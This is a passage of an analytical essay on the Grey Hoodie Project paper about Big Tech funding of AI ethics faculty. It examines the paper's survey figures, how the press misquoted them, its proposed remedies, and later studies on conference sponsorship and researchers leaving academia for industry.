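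Mohamed Abdalla is an awkward case for his own theory because he wrote this paper even though he gets some of his funding from Vector and once interned at Google. On the podcast, he said it was very difficult to assume that he had not "been corrupted by repeated exposure".

The Grey Hoodie Project also describes academics who published policy views that suited the industry, then received industry money, then published more of the same without disclosing the funding. The failure to disclose is bad whatever the explanation. But the views came first, so the money can't have created them. It could still have changed the wider debate, because a company that funds people who already agree with it helps them hire students and publish more. The balance of published opinion can then shift without anyone changing their mind. This explanation is more believable than one in which professors adjust their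 views to please a sponsor, and it doesn't require them to be dishonest.

### Company data and elite departments

A ban on company money could also make critical research harder, because companies own the systems and data that critics want to study. The Abdallas acknowledge the "near impossibility" of doing critical work without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, and accept that well-meaning academics must therefore expose themselves to conflicts of interest. They answer that legislation could force companies to open their systems to academics without company ties.

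Abdalla told The Register that he expected governments to eventually create an expert regulator with the power to demand code and data, but feared that industry would co-opt it. He thought lawmakers in the European Union might be ready to act, but doubted that regulators in the United States and Canada had the will.

This reply works only if the law comes first, because a university that cut its ties with companies earlier would lose whatever access those ties had brought. But "near impossibility" is too strong. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini found large errors in commercial face-analysis software by testing the products, without seeing the code. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a product that anyone can try, but much less about a recommendation system whose effects depend on private data about its users.

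The choice of four elite departments is a simpler problem. The Abdallas picked two public and two private universities, two in the east and two in the west. They cite research showing that funding and computing power are concentrated at elite universities like these, and they could have argued that these departments matter more than most because they train so many future professors. Instead, they conceded near the end of the paper that their results do not generalise, although they had earlier presented the 58% as a figure for "AI ethics faculty" in general. The objection therefore applies to the sentence presenting the 58%, but not to the survey itself.

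### The proposed remedies

The Abdallas want every researcher to fully disclose their funding, including all past affiliations. Missing information was their biggest obstacle, and disclosure would let someone repeat the survey without classing a third of the ethics faculty as unknown. They don't expect disclosure to solve the problem, because in public health, they write, it only indicates that a problem exists.

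The Abdallas want universities to publish their positions on company funding. A university might set one rule for everyone, leave the decision to its departments, or let companies give money to a department or a national funding body but not to individual researchers. Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that universities would have to defend a position once they had made it public. But the Abdallas frame the choice unfairly when they write that allowing direct funding implies letting Big Tech dictate what sort of questions public institutions study. A university could accept unrestricted grants without agreeing to that.

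Sequestration, or cutting researchers' financial ties to the companies, would go further. On the podcast, Abdalla proposed doing this through AI ethics departments separate from computer science, much as bioethics is separate from medicine and biology. Their members could have no relationship with the companies. He admitted he was no expert on the history of bioethics. The Abdallas kept this proposal in the January version, but in the conference paper they ask more vaguely for a stricter code of "ethics and operation", separate from the traditional computer science department.

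Either arrangement requires distinguishing technical research, which companies could still fund, from ethical research, which they could not. The Abdallas' own complaints show how hard this is. They object that computer scientists reduce fairness to a mathematical problem, and they criticise a workshop organised by Google researchers for concentrating on protecting data from adversaries at the expense of privacy as a human right. If fairness mathematics and data security count as technical, Google could keep funding the narrow work that the Abdallas dislike. They also want computer science to "actively court antagonistic thinkers", which would be harder if the ethicists had all moved to another department.

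Abdalla suggested to Williams that a central body manage industry money for elite universities, which would avoid this difficulty. If companies paid into a common fund and the body chose the recipients, no company could reward or drop a particular professor. A company could still threaten to cut its contribution to the fund, so the body would need several large donors or some public money to resist.

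Abdalla had doubts about this body because of resistance from senior computer scientists with close industry ties. He separately explained that academics who care about the issue don't act because "whoever acts first is most likely to get harmed". This risk is a serious obstacle to sequestration but hardly applies to disclosure, since a professor can post a full CV without waiting for anyone else.

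The Abdallas think that the conflict of interest is systemic and that effective solutions therefore have to come from government or institutional policy. On the podcast, Abdalla argued that computer scientists turn to industry because public research budgets have not kept up with the amount of research, probably in part because technology companies pay too little tax. He wanted governments to fix the tax code. If some of the extra revenue went to research grants, a university that refused company money could apply for those instead, and it would lose less by acting first.

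## Later citations and newer measurements

### How writers quoted the figures

Most writers who quoted the Abdallas' percentages left out a condition that changes what the figures mean. After Gebru's exit, the figures appeared in VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*, Schwab's story for Fast Company and, in April 2021, The Register's *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar*.

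In 2022, Klaudia Jazwinska, a research fellow at Princeton, gave a much higher figure in *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a post on the Princeton CITP blog. The journalist David Sirota quoted the survey in *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco* in 2023. The table compares their wording with the Abdallas' counts.

| Source | Wording | The Abdallas' count | What the wording leaves out |
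|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | "nearly 60%" of research faculty with known funding sources | 77 of 149 (52%) | The 58% covers only AI faculty or ethics faculty |
| Fast Company | Most AI ethics researchers with known funding, at four universities | 19 of 33 (58%) | Nothing |
| The Register | "58 per cent of AI ethics faculties" | 19 of 33 (58%) | Known funding, four departments |
| Princeton CITP | 84% of computer science professors "receive at least some industry funding" | 125 of 148 (84%) with any past tie | Known ties, four departments, and that old jobs and student funding count |
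| Sirota | 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money" | 19 of 33 (58%) | Known funding, and that the award may be old |

Princeton CITP's 84% is the most misleading of these figures. It very probably comes from the Abdallas' measure of financial association among all computer science faculty, which is also 84%. That measure includes professors whose only tie is a summer internship as a student, but Jazwinska described it as funding that professors receive now. Even in the four departments surveyed, the highest possible share for grants and awards is 73%. Two days later, Slashdot's *The Dangers of CS 'Philanthrocapitalism'* repeated the 84% claim.

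VentureBeat was responsible for its own error, because the Abdallas' preprint gives the 52% for all faculty first and attaches the condition about known funding to each percentage. The Abdallas share the blame for some of the other errors. By April 2021, they had added their loosely worded sentence about 58% of AI ethics faculty looking to Big Tech for money. The Register was slightly more accurate in writing that the faculty "have received" funding, which is what the survey counted.

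Sirota copied the sentence from the conference paper unchanged, quoting the 58% without a condition and the 97% for financial association with its condition. That hardly seems careless, since he trusted the Abdallas' own description of their data.

### From AI ethics to catastrophic risk

Lucas Perry interviewed Mohamed Abdalla about the paper for the Future of Life Institute in November 2020, before Gebru's exit made the paper topical. Perry warned listeners that some of the opinions might be "controversial or inflammatory" to part of the institute's usual audience, and added that the institute took no formal stance on them.

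Near the end, Perry turned to the institute's own subject, very powerful AI, and raised the argument that the United States shouldn't regulate its AI companies because China is racing to beat them. Abdalla called this "the Eric Schmidt argument" and thought the companies contradicted themselves. If they were building something as sensitive as a nuclear weapon, he said, the government should control the work and limit who could do it, as it does with rockets. Yet the companies oppose limits on hiring foreign workers. The contradiction is weaker than he suggested, because a company could sincerely believe that hiring the best foreign researchers keeps the United States ahead.

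Abdalla made a better argument about how lawmakers get advice. He said lawmakers consult industry, academics and the public, and if companies handpick the academics, two of those three groups will give the industry's view. A busy politician may then think that view has wide support. He thought that it might be too late to fix this for the first AI laws, but that the discussion mattered more for "longer-term problems".

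A later congressional meeting was an example of what he had in mind. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, invited academics, as an objective alternative to company leaders, to a roundtable on AI. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, 15 of the 22 who took part had ties to Big Tech. The group defined ties broadly, to include past jobs, consulting, research funding and links to funded organisations. Its count is a good reason to ask for disclosure at such meetings, but it can't show whether 22 academics without ties would have given Khanna different advice.

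Max Tegmark, the institute's president, helped the paper reach people worried about human extinction. He discussed his warnings about AI on Sirota's podcast and afterwards pointed Sirota to the paper. Tegmark compared the situation to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which experts promote the benefits of a comet heading for Earth. Sirota thought the paper helped explain why experts were doing the same with AI. He wrote that Big Tech had infiltrated the universities that study and often promote the technology, "with little regard for the potentially catastrophic downsides". The same argument also appeared in Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook*.

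Gebru, by contrast, had cited the paper to show that a critic who leaves Google for a university will find Big Tech's money there too. Her point depends only on how many faculty had grants, and even the lowest possible share among ethics faculty, 39%, is high enough to support it.

To support his argument, Sirota would still have to show that academics funded by companies worry less about catastrophe than other academics do, and that the funding is the reason. The Abdallas didn't record what anyone thought about catastrophic risk, and many people in their ethics group may never have written about extinction. Some who have may dismiss the risk because they find the arguments for it weak.

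It isn't obvious how company money would influence research. A company might want professors to say that its systems are safe, or it might just as easily prefer that they study a distant catastrophe instead of the biased product it is selling now.

Sirota offered the Reuters report on Google's review of sensitive topics as "recent proof" of influence on faculty. The report was more than two years old by then, and it concerned Google's employees, not professors with Google grants. His passage from Rana Foroohar's book *Don't Be Evil* was more relevant because it addressed how Google chooses whom to fund. A US Senate aide told Foroohar that Google supports researchers whose work suits its business or hurts its competitors, on subjects such as copyright, patents, net neutrality and AI. But this is one aide's opinion, and most of those subjects have nothing to do with catastrophe.

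Gebru has kept to her original point. In the July/August 2026 issue of Scientific American, she said that the incentives of American science should be "decoupled from corporations or the military" and that funding "needs to come from a different place". Her argument does not depend on any particular percentage from the survey.

### Scholars who cite the paper

Academic authors can cite the Grey Hoodie paper without relying on its data. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025), a review of the literature on Big Tech's influence written for a NeurIPS workshop, lists the Abdallas among people who have discussed the companies' part in AI's harms. A later footnote recommends their paper for its comparison with tobacco and as a "comprehensive analysis" of Big Tech in academia. The review doesn't use the paper's survey, and "comprehensive" is a generous description because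 the survey covered only four departments.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite other work even on some points that the Abdallas also covered. The Abdallas had counted FAccT's Big Tech sponsors, but for that point the review cites a 2022 study of the conference by Young, Katell and Krafft. It cites Whittaker's 2021 essay on capture for the idea that Big Tech's influence goes unnoticed because it is everywhere. One review can't represent a whole literature, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues clearly value the Abdallas' paper for its tobacco analogy and use other sources for numbers.

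Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues prefer numbers from conference papers. Birhane and colleagues found that the share with a Big Tech author at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues present this as a share of the conferences' publications, but Princeton CITP explains that the analysis covered only top-cited papers. Birhane and colleagues also found that corporate presence was stronger among the papers that went on to receive the most citations, so the share among all papers was probably lower. For comparison, Google's researchers co-wrote 167 of the 1,428 papers at NeurIPS in 2019, or about 12%.

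Birhane and colleagues also used a wider measure, which counted papers with either a corporate author or corporate funding. Nearly 80% of the papers they examined from 2018–19 met it. This measure solves a problem in the Abdallas' survey by tying the company to a particular paper and year. But it combines papers written by company staff with papers that companies only helped to fund, so it also mixes the two questions that people confused after Gebru's exit.

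Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues go further and argue that Big Tech has steered the field towards scaling, the belief that progress comes mainly from bigger models and more data. They point out that scaling favours companies over universities because companies own the data and computing power it requires. That is a plausible motive, but bigger models also worked better, so researchers with no company ties had good reason to pursue them too. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to find out whether researchers with company money turned to scaling earlier or more often than similar researchers without it.

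They also report that 7 of the 12 NeurIPS board members in 2025 had corporate affiliations, as did the treasurer and secretary. This count has the same weakness as the Abdallas' count of workshop organisers, since an affiliation doesn't show whose interests someone serves.

### Sponsorship and the question of control

The dataset in Jazwinska's blog post is better than one would expect from its 84% figure. She listed the 2019 to 2021 sponsors of the 25 leading computer science conferences, as ranked by citation measures. The ten sponsors that supported the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind. The National Science Foundation was the only frequent or generous supporter that wasn't a technology company. It backed five of the conferences, typically with $15,000 to $25,000 each time.

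A company that paid at least $50,000 to sponsor CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, in 2021 would have received 34 benefits. Across the conferences, top sponsors' benefits included private meeting rooms, advertising and access to databases of attendees interested in jobs. Jazwinska couldn't work out total spending because some conferences published only sponsors' names and others gave wide price ranges. She accepted that industry money doesn't necessarily compromise the research of those who take it.

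The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied under the post that it contained no evidence of actual "control". He wrote that the conferences he had helped to run covered their core costs from registration fees and spent company money on extras such as student travel, so they could go ahead without it. That is a strong answer to the headline, though it is less reassuring for students who need travel grants than for organisers. Another commenter suggested that companies sponsor conferences mainly to recruit, which is consistent with the benefits they buy.

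Dietterich also suggested a different explanation for the companies' influence, which was that they have hired so many professors that academically minded researchers may now be setting the companies' agenda, instead of executives setting the agenda for academics. He still thought universities had to act as a counterweight to industry on questions such as who gains power from AI, and that anyone who took company money for such work should have an advisory committee check it.

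### What happens to researchers who leave

Newer research on careers makes it possible to check part of Dietterich's explanation. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago has summarised a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking academic publications to US Census Bureau records of employers and pay. These records avoid the gaps that the Abdallas found on professors' web pages.

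The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. In a 2023 study cited by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues found that the share of PhD graduates in AI-related fields at US and Canadian universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020.

Pay is an obvious reason. In 2001 the best-paid 1% of researchers in industry earned about twice as much as the best-paid 1% in universities. By the end of the period they earned about five times as much ($1.94 million compared with $392,000).

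After researchers moved permanently to industry, they published 65% fewer papers a year on average. Their patents rose by 530%, but from a low base, since their chance of patenting anything in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

The drop in publishing counts against Dietterich's more hopeful explanation. If former professors had brought academic habits with them and set the companies' agenda, they should have kept publishing at about their old rate. The average may hide a difference between people in research labs such as Google Brain, which Dietterich had in mind, and people who moved to product teams. The comparison also can't show that employers suppressed anything, because some researchers may have left universities because they were tired of writing papers.

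The result closest to the Abdallas' subject is that, from around 2017, AI academics who stayed at universities earned a growing share of their income from second jobs. A professor who consults for a company every week has a stronger reason to avoid offending it than one who won a small award from it ten years ago. But a second job might not be with a Big Tech company, and a research grant paid to the university would not count as a second job.

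Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders worry more about which researchers leave academia. Their essay *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, which first appeared in *Nature* and which Schneier posted on Schneier on Security in March 2026, cites a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues based on nearly seven million papers. According to the study's model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with average citations who were ten years into theirs.

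The figure is so large partly because it compares two groups that differ in both age and citations. It also doesn't show how many people move, since 100 times a tiny chance can still be small. But it suggests that companies recruit heavily among the people who would otherwise lead university departments in twenty years.

Schneier and Sanders fear that this will deprive society of "independent critique and ethical scrutiny". If they are right, universities could lose critics of the companies even if no grant ever changed a professor's mind. The study doesn't test this because it doesn't separate these critics from other machine learning and AI researchers. Gebru's career fits their concern, since she was already well known for exposing bias in commercial software when Google hired her.

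Schneier and Sanders also report that industry research jobs that allow publishing can attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that don't. Researchers evidently value the freedom to publish, and universities can offer it even when they can't match industry pay. Companies can also offer this freedom but later withdraw it, as Gebru found.

### No repeat of the faculty survey

These studies all count people, papers, sponsors or job moves, and none tests whether company funding changes what a professor studies or concludes. The Census study comes closest to measuring an effect, because it compared researchers' output before and after a move, but the change it examined was a new employer, not a grant. Mohamed Abdalla later worked on a 2023 study of industry's presence in language technology research, but that was not a second faculty survey.

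Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, although the Abdallas offered to share their data on request. A new survey could start with the same 267 professors and count how many have gained a tie since 2020. Asking the professors directly, or checking companies' announcements of award winners, would probably settle many of the cases that the Abdallas had to mark as unknown. Recording the size and date of each award would also be useful.
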